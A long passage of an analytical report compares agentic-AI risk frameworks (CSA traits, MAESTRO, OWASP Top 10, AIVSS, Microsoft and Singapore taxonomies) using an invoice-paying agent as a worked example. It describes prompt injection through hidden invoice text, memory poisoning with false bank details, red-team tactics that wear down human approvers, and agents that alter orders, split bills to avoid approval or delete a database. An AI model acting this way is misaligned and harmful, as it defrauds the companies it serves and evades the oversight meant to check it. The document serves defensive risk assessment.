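An agent's account has to hold the permissions for every task the agent might perform. Broad permissions expose more than a routine task requires, while narrow ones restrict what the agent can do. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, agents often end up with too many permissions because each new tool adds a few more and nobody reviews the total. Users may then be able to get the agent to do things they have no right to do themselves. The paper recommends separate identities for reading data, changing data and administering the system, with temporary permissions for the occasional task that needs more. It also recommends regular checks for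 permissions the agent never uses.

The single account also makes it hard for investigators to establish who was responsible for an action, because the logs record what the agent's account did but not who asked for it. The company may also break rules that require records of what each user did, and an employee who repeatedly abuses the agent may go unnoticed. To prevent this, the company can record the user behind each action and give every request an identifier that stays with it through all the agents and tools involved.

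A third problem is replacing the account's password or key. Everything the agent does depends on that credential, so a mistake could bring the whole system down, and companies put off replacing it. This may help explain the unchanged keys that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about. The suggested remedies include automating the replacement with software, replacing credentials in stages, and giving each combination of agent and tool its own credential.

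Most of this applies directly to the invoice agent, but the advice on attribution needs adjusting. The paper focuses on which user made a request, whereas most of the invoice agent's work begins with an email from a supplier. The company should therefore also record the message behind each payment. If a hidden instruction later diverts a payment, investigators can trace it to a particular PDF and look for other payments prompted by the same sender.

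Giving each tool its own credential also moves the system's design towards the pattern that the paper calls "least-privilege service identity", which has its own risks. Permissions may be scattered over so many accounts that nobody can tell what the whole system can do. A team that adopts this mitigation should therefore update its profile straight away rather than at the next periodic review.

### Gaps in the method

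The paper covers only security, and the Cloud Security Alliance refers readers to other sources for general AI safety and ordinary cybersecurity. Some entries in its catalogue apply to honest mistakes, particularly the one on blind spots. But the catalogue describes consequences almost entirely in terms of security, and it would not prompt anyone to think of the small supplier with no website. Step 1 might bring suppliers to mind because it includes identifying who will interact with the system, but it does not include identifying how the system could harm them.

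The approach also lacks a scale for likelihood or impact. In Step 4, the team ranks mitigations by the likelihood and potential impact of the risks, but none of the steps explains how to estimate either. Two teams could therefore draw up the same profile and find the same risks but rank them in opposite orders.

The traits are of little help in judging how severe a risk is, because they describe how an agent reaches its tools, not what the tools do. An agent that books meeting rooms could have the same profile as one that pays invoices. The capability categories that Khoo and colleagues developed in Singapore would distinguish the two.

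The paper also tries to connect its traits to other security resources. One table links them to MAESTRO, another Cloud Security Alliance framework, which divides an agentic system into seven layers for threat modelling. The table assigns trust, for example, to the layers for security and compliance and for the wider agent ecosystem. It has six rows and omits tool usage, the category with the most patterns. Tool usage would have fit in the ecosystem layer, where Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, had listed the misuse of tools as a threat almost six months earlier. A team that relied on the table could leave the payment system out of its threat model for the invoice agent.

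The links to MITRE ATLAS are less reliable. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's goals at different stages of an attack, from techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. The paper names six ATLAS tactics that particular traits might lead a team to investigate, including "Takeover Attacks", "Policy Bypassing" and "Knowledge Tampering". None of the six is among the 16 tactics in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). Later changes to ATLAS do not explain the mismatch. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS had 15 tactics in September 2025, two months after the paper came out, and MITRE has since added only "Lateral Movement".

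The closest matches are techniques, such as "Poison AI Model" and "Training Data Poisoning". The Cloud Security Alliance describes its examples as illustrative, so a team can still use traits to search ATLAS, but it should search the techniques and ignore the names in the paper. For the invoice agent, this search finds useful entries. One covers malicious instructions that attackers plant where an AI system will read them later, and it mentions invoices as one hiding place. Another, which MITRE added in September 2025, covers the poisoning of an agent's memory.

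ATLAS can also supply some of the evidence about likelihood that the paper lacks. Since September 2025, MITRE has given techniques a maturity level, which shows whether an attack has worked only in research, has succeeded in a demonstration on a realistic system, or has been used in a real incident. The levels do not indicate how often attacks happen, but a team choosing between two risks could reasonably start with the one that attackers have already exploited.

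In its conclusion, the Cloud Security Alliance calls the paper a "working draft" and says that benchmarks and formal standards still have to follow. The text is unfinished in places. For example, it announces three dimensions for describing agentic systems and then presents seven traits, and "intent inferring" appears in a list of perception patterns but has no entry. The section on learning is more confusing. According to a table there, corrupted knowledge is easier to detect when learning is local, whereas according to the text above it, isolation can make detection harder. Both could be true in different circumstances, but a designer choosing between local and global learning would want to know which.

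### Why the method is so open

Some of these gaps are deliberate. The Cloud Security Alliance avoids prescribing how to build agents because it expects designs to keep changing. A method tied to the architectures of 2025 would soon need replacing, but one based on traits can stay in use as people add new traits and revise old ones. The Alliance also argues that different systems need different defences. Designers have to guard against manipulation when agents make decisions through a kind of market, and against failures of control when agents are organised in a hierarchy.

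The paper is also meant to supplement an organisation's existing security work. This is a fair answer to the complaint about scales, because many companies already score likelihood and impact, and a separate scale for agents would make it harder to compare an agent's risks with the company's other risks.

The same answer is less convincing for combinations of traits. A company's existing procedures are unlikely to cover them, and the Cloud Security Alliance itself expects many of the risks to arise from them. The Alliance could have advised companies to go through the patterns in pairs without tying anyone to a particular architecture.

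### The invoice agent's trait profile

To write a profile of the invoice agent, the team needs to know how the agent treats the second agent's answers and whether anything checks its requests to the payment system. The agent's description includes neither fact. Suppose the developers reply that the agent accepts the answers as they are and calls the payment system directly. The team can then complete the profile.

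| Trait | Pattern | How it appears in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control and orchestration | Centralised | The invoice agent tells the second agent what to look up |
| Interaction and communication | Direct | The two agents exchange requests and answers |
| Planning | Reactive, with some plan-based actions | A matching invoice under $5,000 triggers a payment, but the agent works out for itself how to deal with a mismatch |
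| Perception and context | Contextual for suppliers, limited for payments | It remembers earlier dealings with suppliers but cannot see what the company has already paid |
| Learning and knowledge sharing | Local | Only the invoice agent uses its memory |
| Trust | Boundary-based | It accepts the second agent's answers without checking them |
| Tool usage: access | Direct | No broker stands between it and the payment system |
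| Tool usage: authority | Agent service identity | Every action runs under one service account |

The profile contains ten patterns, and the paper lists 23 risks for them. Some of these risks hardly matter here. For instance, if the invoice agent became overloaded, the company would pay a few bills late. Other risks should rank near the top of the list.

According to the entry on reactive actions, outsiders can exploit a predictable rule. In this case, a supplier could exploit the $5,000 limit by splitting a large bill. Under NIST's Map, the group relied on the clerk's experience to find this risk, but an engineer who had never worked in accounts could find it using this entry. The entry on limited perception helps identify the risk of double payment, because the agent can't see the company's payment history. The entry on service identity draws attention to the account's permissions, including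 the power to change orders.

That last permission is more worrying when combined with plan-based actions. Suppose a supplier raises its prices by 3% and the next invoice no longer matches the order. The agent's goal is to get bills paid, and the mismatch prevents payment, so it changes the price in the order to match the invoice and sends the money. This risk requires no attacker, but it does require both traits, because an agent that followed a fixed rule would have stopped at the mismatch, and an agent whose account had fewer permissions could not have changed the order.

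Boundary-based trust and memory are also dangerous together. They allow false bank details for a supplier to pass from a web page through the second agent into the invoice agent's memory. A single false report could then send every later payment for that supplier to the attacker, whereas without memory it might misdirect only one. The memory would do no harm if the agent checked each report with the supplier before saving it.

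For this risk, the trait profile improves on Map, but a team using it could still miss the paper's best description of the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance explains how untrustworthy data can gain credibility by passing through a series of trusted agents, but it puts this explanation under transactional trust, which is not in the invoice agent's profile. Similarly, the question about two agents acting on the same input is under decentralised control, and the invoice agent's control is centralised. It would be sensible to read the whole catalogue once before using the profile to select entries.

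## Threat models and ranked threat lists: MAESTRO and OWASP

Threat modelling organises the search for risks around a system's parts instead of its traits. Security engineers already had several methods for this when agents appeared. Microsoft's classic STRIDE method sorts threats into six categories, including spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and tampering. In February 2025, Huang compared STRIDE with five other methods and thought each was useful for part of the job. But none dealt properly with threats that come from an agent's autonomy, such as a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains.

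Hidden text in an invoice is a good test of this criticism. The sender tampers with nothing inside the company, because the agent makes every change under its own login. An experienced engineer might classify the attack as elevation of privilege, another of STRIDE's categories, but probably only if she already knew about prompt injection.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang's alternative is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Each of its seven layers comes with a list of threats.

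| Layer | What it contains | One of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model at the agent's core | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave when an attacker activates it |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the software that retrieves from them | An attacker alters stored data, and the agent acts on it |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits developers use to build agents | A software library contains malicious code |
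| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud services the agent runs on | An attacker hijacks the servers to mine cryptocurrency |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Sensitive data leak through the logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Protections that cut across the other layers | An attacker slips past an AI agent that guards the system |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Business applications, users and other agents | An attacker manipulates an agent into misusing its tools |

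The procedure has six steps. The team first divides its system into the seven layers and defines the agents' capabilities, goals and interactions. It goes through the threats for each layer and adapts them to its own system, then looks for threats that cross layers. It then estimates likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and puts them in place and keeps monitoring. Huang refers to a risk matrix for the estimates but does not supply one.

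The third step sets MAESTRO apart from a list of components like the one NIST's Map 4 produces. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4) and gains access to a running agent. The attacker then plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2), and the next update trains the model on that data (layer 1). Someone who examined only the model would find the damage but not its origin. Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat, including stolen access that spreads from one layer to the next and a misaligned goal that passes from agent to agent. His only technique for finding them is to consider how a weakness in one layer could affect the others. A team could make this more concrete by drawing the route each piece of outside information takes through the system.

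Huang's lists contain 50 threats, 13 of them in the agent ecosystem, and their coverage is uneven. Every threat in layer 6 concerns AI agents that work as security tools, so that list has little use for a company without such a tool and doesn't cover whether the company's ordinary agents hold too many permissions. None of the seven lists includes prompt injection, although "agent goal manipulation" in layer 7 describes its likely result. Huang mentions prompt injection only in a separate section on architecture patterns, as a threat to conversational agents.

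*MAESTRO v2* (2026) may close some of these gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance, which published the original, released it for open peer review on 22 June. It has ten layers in three domains, and some of the layers cut across the whole system and cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity management.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used the seven-layer version to look for vulnerabilities in a working prototype of an agent that monitors a computer network.

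### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

MAESTRO leaves a team with dozens of threats in no particular order. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, is best known for short lists of the most serious weaknesses in software. It released a list of this kind for agents in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed over more than a year, and a board of outside experts then evaluated the list. The board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

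| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden or misleading instructions turn the agent towards an attacker's aims |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have, often through inherited or leaked credentials |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside tools, models or agents bring in malicious behaviour |
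| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts its later decisions |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and grows |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much |
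| 10. Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own |

Sotiropoulos (2026), who chaired the project, describes the selection in *Agentic Security* as a combination of real incidents and expert opinion. The project also held a public consultation, whose participants included JPMorgan, Airbus and the UK's financial regulator. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), cites a specific case for six of the ten entries. Its example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, in which hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. For rogue agents, it cites Replit, a software company whose coding agent deleted a production database. It names no incident for entries 3, 7, 8 and 9, so their inclusion relies more on expert judgement.

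The order of the entries deserves less weight than the numbering suggests. Neither the launch post nor the press release gives a method for ranking them, and another OWASP project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), orders similar risks differently. Its list of ten core risks, supposedly in descending order of severity, puts manipulation of an agent's goals last, while the Top 10 puts it first. When the AIVSS team surveyed its contributors in December 2025, they placed it among the three most severe. Their average ratings for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale, so even these experts saw no large gaps between the risks. A company should probably consider all ten entries and set its own order.

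OWASP also has a longer list, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, first published in February 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* counts 15 threats in it. The longer list is a reference for detailed threat modelling, while the Top 10 focuses on the risks OWASP considers most critical. OWASP updated the longer list to version 1.1 to match the Top 10, although the AIVSS team regards the Top 10 as largely based on its own categories. MAESTRO can be used with either list. MAESTRO's *Overview*, part of a threat modelling playbook, presents the layers as a complement to OWASP's threats.

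### How AIVSS scores a threat

The Top 10 gives no figure for how serious an entry is in a particular system. AIVSS is OWASP's attempt to provide one. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The score starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with which security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10. AIVSS adds an uplift for the features that make an agent more dangerous than ordinary software, then reduces the total if the company has good mitigations:

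Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten features of the agent: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. An agent scores 0 for autonomy if a person approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only in non-critical settings, and 1 if it acts alone in production or critical systems. For memory, it scores 0 if it keeps nothing, 0.5 if it remembers only the current session, and 1 if it has long-term memory.

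The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the threat is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP sets cautious defaults of 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1 for the mitigation factor.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the assistant's features add up to 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from the Low band to High (7.0 to 8.9). OWASP concludes that in such a case the company should restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or increasing human oversight, because patching the flaw would achieve little.

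The result depends on some debatable judgements, however. OWASP gives this assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goals. But the scoring guide reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow or run code, and allows half a point for those that can change only their own instructions or settings. Half a point would give a score of 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 6.7, which is Medium. Because OWASP advises teams to go by the bands and ignore differences within them, this change could affect how soon a team deals with the problem.

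The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so agent features raise low scores the most. Long-term memory adds almost 0.8 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, but only about 0.06 to one scored 9.4. This also pushes scores together at the top of the scale. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but final scores from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High. If a company's own scores are this close together, it will have a hard time deciding which flaws to address first.

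OWASP multiplies a threat's score by 0.67 if the threat has strong mitigations. This lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no such threat can rank above Medium, however much damage it could do if the mitigations failed. OWASP calls the 0.67 figure provisional and plans to adjust it once companies report how well their mitigations work.

AIVSS also does little to estimate likelihood. Its threat multiplier reflects whether an attack exists, not how often a company should expect one. If a team working through NIST's Map function had left the probability of prompt injection blank, AIVSS would not help them fill it in.

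### Microsoft's taxonomy and failures without an attacker

MAESTRO and OWASP's lists deal mainly with attacks. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy with a wider scope. The team catalogued failures from its own tests, refined the list with colleagues across the company, and interviewed outside developers of agents (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025).

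The taxonomy separates security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new with agents from known ones, such as bias, that matter more in agents. One safety failure in Microsoft's taxonomy is a system that gives some users worse service than others without being instructed to. The small supplier with no website is treated similarly, although a supplier is not exactly a user of the invoice agent. Nobody attacks the system in that case, so a team would struggle to place the failure in OWASP's Top 10.

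Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) presents a second version of the taxonomy, with seven new categories added after a year of tests on deployed agents. They include attacks through images or hidden text on a screen, false information that an attacker introduces early in a session to bias later steps, and agents that reveal how they work to anyone who asks. All seven concern attacks or information that would help an attacker, so the update expanded the security side of the taxonomy and left the safety side largely unchanged.

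### Can a list find anything new?

One objection to threat lists is that a team will find only the threats already on them. Microsoft's update supports this, because its testers found some failures that the first version had not anticipated. Two of the new categories, which a company relying on the 2025 list could have missed, were especially useful to attackers. Contaminating a session early was highly effective and difficult to detect, and many of the most damaging attacks depended on getting the agent to reveal details of its own design.

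Many of the same people write these lists, and where the lists agree, it is partly because their writers have talked to one another. Having several lists therefore helps less than it might seem. Two members of Microsoft's red team sat on OWASP's review board, and Huang, who created MAESTRO, also contributed to the Top 10.

The same tests also support the use of lists. Microsoft's testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Their most reliable way in was prompt injection through outside content, which they often combined with memory poisoning. The 2025 taxonomy included all three weaknesses, so a team that worked through it carefully would have checked for them.

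A shared list is also quick to use. Leath and Huang (2026) observe in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that developers are putting agents into production before anyone has modelled the threats. A team with one free afternoon can realistically work through ten entries, but probably can't build a threat model from scratch. A common list also makes results easier to compare, because it gives companies a shared reference that NIST's Map does not. If two companies assess similar agents against the Top 10 and only one finds a problem with memory, they know what to discuss.

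Teams can also turn the entries into tests. Microsoft recommends making its seven new categories mandatory for red teams. It wants teams to ask whether each failure could occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether an existing control would detect or prevent it. It describes the taxonomy as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". A team can tick "memory poisoning" on a checklist without knowing its own system well enough to describe how the poisoning would happen.

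The reply is convincing for attacks, where the lists are fairly good and their authors keep adding to them. It is much less convincing for failures without an attacker. Regular updates will not fix that, because the authors are looking for attacks. A team should therefore combine a threat list with a method that starts from the people an agent affects. It should ask those people about possible harms before it opens the list, so that the list does not narrow their thinking.

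### The layers and the Top 10 applied to the invoice agent

A security engineer applying MAESTRO to the invoice agent starts with layer 1, the model, which comes from an outside supplier. Someone could have planted a trigger in it, and the company has few ways to check. Layer 2 contains the order database and the agent's memory of its suppliers, and an attacker who altered either could redirect money. Layer 3 includes the toolkit and the software that extracts text from PDFs, and layer 4 covers the servers.

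In layer 5 she finds a risk that she had not found using NIST's Map or the trait profile. The agent's logs may contain suppliers' names and bank details, and more employees can probably read the logs than can open the payment system. Layer 6 does not apply because the company has no AI security agent. In layer 7 she considers how someone could get the agent to misuse the payment system.

She then looks for threats that cross layers by following a false bank account number from a web page to the second agent (layer 7), into the invoice agent's memory (layer 2), and out through the payment system (layer 7). Unlike Map, MAESTRO makes looking for such routes a separate step, but she still has to trace them herself.

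The Top 10 takes less time to apply. Hidden text in a PDF is goal hijacking, and the false account number it leaves behind is memory poisoning. The service account's power to change orders falls under identity and privilege abuse. The second agent's unchecked answers fall under insecure communication between agents if an attacker can forge or alter them. The invoice agent would count as a rogue agent if it split a $9,000 bill on its own initiative to avoid the approval queue. Unexpected code execution hardly applies unless the agent can run programs.

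Sotiropoulos illustrates human-agent trust exploitation with an AI assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, and an employee approves the fraudulent payment. The engineer realises that the same could happen at this company with invoices over $5,000. She had expected the approval step to catch a false account number, but the employee who approves the invoice sees only the agent's recommendation and may have no reason to doubt it.

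Neither MAESTRO's layers nor the OWASP Top 10 helps her identify the risk that the agent will pay a bill twice after a supplier sends a reminder. Cascading failures is the closest match, but a double payment doesn't set off a chain of other failures.

The most serious threat on her list is a hidden instruction that saves a false bank account to memory, because it could divert every later payment to that supplier. To score this threat, she first needs its CVSS score. She treats the agent and everything its service account controls as one system. The attacker can reach it from the internet by email and needs no login, special conditions, or action from an employee. The attack severely damages the integrity of the payment data but doesn't expose information or shut anything down. Under CVSS version 4.0, these conditions produce a score of 8.7. The score would be somewhat higher if she counted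 the payment system separately.

She then rates the ten features, assuming that the logs record payments but only part of the agent's reasoning.

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It pays invoices under $5,000 without approval |
| Tools | 1 | Its account can send money and change orders |
| Natural language | 1 | Text in emails and invoices influences what it pays |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses a narrow range of information about orders and suppliers |
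| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Its actions vary, within the limits of the matching rule |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs are incomplete |
| Memory | 1 | It keeps supplier details from one task to the next |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same service account |
| Other agents | 0.5 | It works with one known agent |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own instructions, tools or code |

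The feature scores add up to 6. With OWASP's default multiplier, the uplift is (10 − 8.7) × 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.76. Without mitigations, the final score is 9.5, which is Critical. The zero for identity is odd, because the fixed service account is one of the agent's main weaknesses. Only the score for tools reflects its excessive permissions.

Suppose the company requires an employee to phone the supplier, on a number the company already had, before anyone can change a bank account. If tests show that the agent cannot get around this check, the mitigation counts as strong and the score falls to 9.46 × 0.67 = 6.3, or Medium. Removing the agent's long-term memory instead would lower the score only from 9.5 to 9.3, if the CVSS score stayed the same. But it could reduce the loss caused by one successful email from $40,000, the estimate under Map, to a single payment of $4,000. The engineer should put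 both dollar amounts next to the score when she takes her list to the manager.

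## Singapore's frameworks for agents

Three public bodies in Singapore have published guidance on agents, and all three look for risks mainly in what an agent can do. GovTech, the government's technology agency, maintains a register of risks and controls. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) helps organisations decide whether a task suits an agent and how tightly to limit the agent. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore covers ways to trace an attacker's influence through a system. The documents are meant to work together. IMDA refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency for threat modelling, and it adapted its diagram of an agent's parts from the other two agencies.

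### Why GovTech starts from capabilities

Khoo and colleagues call their method the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. TrustX has a separate framework with the same abbreviation. Khoo and colleagues define a capability as an action that a system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it has. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* adds a practical test that requires both the action and the means. An agent that can open a terminal but has no permission to execute commands does not have the capability to run code. By the same test, the invoice agent can change orders because its service account has permission to, even though nobody gave it that job.

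Khoo and colleagues give three reasons for starting with capabilities. First, tools are too numerous and change too fast. Several competing products let an agent search the web, and a separate set of rules for each would soon be inconsistent or obsolete. Second, considering capabilities also helps an organisation decide where to focus its effort, since an agent that can do more is generally riskier. Third, people without technical training can understand risks that come from actions. An accounts clerk, for example, knows a great deal about what can go wrong when someone pays a bill.

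The number of capabilities an agent has is a crude measure of its risk, because an agent that can only send payments could do more damage than one that searches the web, writes reports and draws pictures. Khoo and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending stricter controls for capabilities with a significant impact.

### From a risk source to a control

The framework groups risks by three sources: components, design and capabilities. Components are each agent's model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how the agents connect, what each may access, and how well people can monitor them. Every agent has components and a design, so every assessment includes a baseline of risks from these two sources. Capabilities add further risks that depend on what the agent can do.

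| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and managing goals; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversing in natural language; handling images, audio or video; communicating officially for the organisation; making business transactions; searching the internet; operating a computer through its screen; using other programmatic interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

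A team describes a risk by combining a source, a failure mode and a hazard, which is the resulting harm. The three failure modes are that the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Of the nine categories of hazard, four cover security hazards, such as lost or stolen data, and five cover safety hazards, such as misinformation.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries. The source of the risk is the agent's capability to manage files and data, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazard is damage to applications and infrastructure. The register links the risk to technical controls, such as a limit on how many queries the agent may send.

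Four components, three aspects of design and 13 capabilities make 20 sources of risk. Combining these with three failure modes and nine hazards gives 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 combinations, many of them nonsensical. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. Their draft register contains 46 risks, of which 11 come from components, seven from design and 28 from capabilities. The evidence requirement excludes far-fetched risks, but it also excludes real risks that nobody has documented yet, and a field this young probably has many of them.

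Each control has a level. Organisations must adopt Level 0 controls as they stand and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls. Level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. To address the risk that the model is not capable or reliable enough, Level 0 includes testing several models before deployment and logging all of the chosen model's inputs and outputs. Level 1 adds human approval before high-impact actions. Level 2 adds a review of the system card, the developer's own report on the model.

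The last step is to assess the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For example, a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one, or two capabilities may interact in a way that neither capability's entry in the register covers. Like the Cloud Security Alliance, GovTech recognises the risks of combined capabilities, but a team that follows GovTech's steps in order will consider them only after choosing its controls.

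### Choosing the relevant risks

A team first selects the register entries that match its agent. It then rates each risk's impact and likelihood, both from 1 to 5. Impact depends on the field the agent works in, its specific use, the sensitivity of its data and how critical the system is. Likelihood depends mostly on the failure mode, including how easily someone could repeat an attack and how much access they would need. The organisation sets a minimum for each rating, and a risk requires controls only if it meets both minimums.

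The paper applies this to two invented agents. One, called Researcher, plans a search, reads web pages and writes a report. Its company sets the minimum scores at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it and need no access to the system, so it counts as relevant. Poisoned memory scores 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, so it is excluded. Ten of the 38 applicable risks remain, with 17 controls.

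The other agent, Vibe Coder, builds simple web apps for people who cannot program. Its company is more cautious and sets both minimums at 3, which leaves 25 relevant risks. These totals are unreliable. The detailed assessment of Researcher marks nine risks as relevant, not ten, and 48 risks supposedly apply to Vibe Coder, although the register contains only 46.

The selection could remove risks that ought to stay. With Researcher's minimums, a catastrophic risk rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would need no controls, while a moderate one rated 3 and 4 would. Leaked payment credentials could easily be a catastrophic risk of this kind for an agent that handles money. An organisation could avoid this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

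The ratings also take existing controls into account. Researcher's team considers it unlikely that a user's text will override the system's instructions, because markers separate the two. The team therefore drops the risk from its list of relevant risks, although the markers are one of the recommended controls. A developer who later removes the markers would find nothing on the list to explain why they were there. It would be safer to rate each risk first without the controls and then with them.

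### A small pilot

Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated the framework empirically. The closest thing to a test is *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025), which presents a web tool that automates the assessment. One language model proposes a list of an agent's capabilities from a description of the agent or its code. Another model then explains how each risk could arise in that agent and rates that risk. A person reviews the output at each stage.

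In a small internal pilot, governance and engineering staff used the tool on agents their organisation was considering deploying. They rated its usability at 4.8 out of 5 and its accuracy at 4.4, and all said it cut assessment time by more than half. One participant reported that it had missed a capability. This error is serious because, unless the user notices it, the assessment omits every risk attached to that capability.

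The pilot supports the claim that the framework is quick and easy to use, but it offers little evidence on whether the framework identifies the right risks. The accuracy figure is based on the opinions of people who had no independent list of risks to compare with. The sample was also small, as Foo and colleagues acknowledge.

GovTech Singapore's *Implementing the ARC Framework* recommends that an organisation adapt the register to local laws and its own systems, then try it on a few different agents before using it more widely. For example, a London law firm might add client confidentiality risks, while an American manufacturer might focus on operational safety.

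### IMDA's assessment before deployment

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers more of an organisation's work than GovTech's register does. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to a press release from her ministry, MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework has four parts: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. Most of the risk identification is in the first part.

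An organisation first decides whether an agent suits the task, and IMDA notes that a fixed workflow may serve some tasks better. If the organisation goes ahead, it bounds the risk by limiting the agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A company can change one without the other. The approval step for invoices over $5,000 reduces the invoice agent's autonomy, while removing its power to edit orders would reduce its action-space.

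IMDA lists factors that raise the impact or the likelihood of harm.

| Factor | What it raises | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance for error in the task | Impact | High: it makes payments |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | High: it sees bank details and remembers suppliers |
| Wide scope of actions, especially changing data | Impact | Fairly high: it can pay and edit orders |
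| Actions that are hard to reverse | Impact | Mixed: honest suppliers usually return money, but fraudsters do not |
| Access to external systems | Both | High: it reads strangers' emails and, through the second agent, the web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Moderate: it follows a matching rule but handles mismatches itself |
| Complex task | Likelihood | Low for most invoices |
| Outside provider or operator | Likelihood | Moderate: the company runs the agent, but a supplier provides the model |
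| Complex system | Likelihood | Low to moderate: it works with one other agent |

IMDA describes the list as non-exhaustive and gives no weights or scale, so two managers could agree on every row and still disagree about whether to deploy the agent. The table is more useful for comparing designs. For instance, if the company stopped the agent from reading the web, one row would improve and none would get worse, although some suppliers might wait longer for payment.

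The framework also lists five types of harmful outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that this list sorts risks by their negative consequences, while the EU AI Act uses a scale from minimal to unacceptable risk. The list is short enough for a team to go through for every action an agent can take. IMDA's example of an unfair action is biased vendor selection in procurement.

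### What changed in version 1.5

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. The four parts stayed the same. The new risk factors include system complexity and the use of third-party agents. IMDA also now counts controls and logging among an agent's core components. It recommends managing changes more carefully, because a small change can have large effects in a complex system.

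The largest addition for risk identification is a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. A company may lose track of how many agents it has. Agents with different goals may work against each other, as when one offers refunds and another blocks them. Pricing agents at competing companies may settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude. A team that assesses one agent at a time will probably miss such risks. For example, suppliers' billing agents that learn which invoices get paid fastest might start splitting bills to stay under $5,000, although nobody at the companies involved had thought of it.

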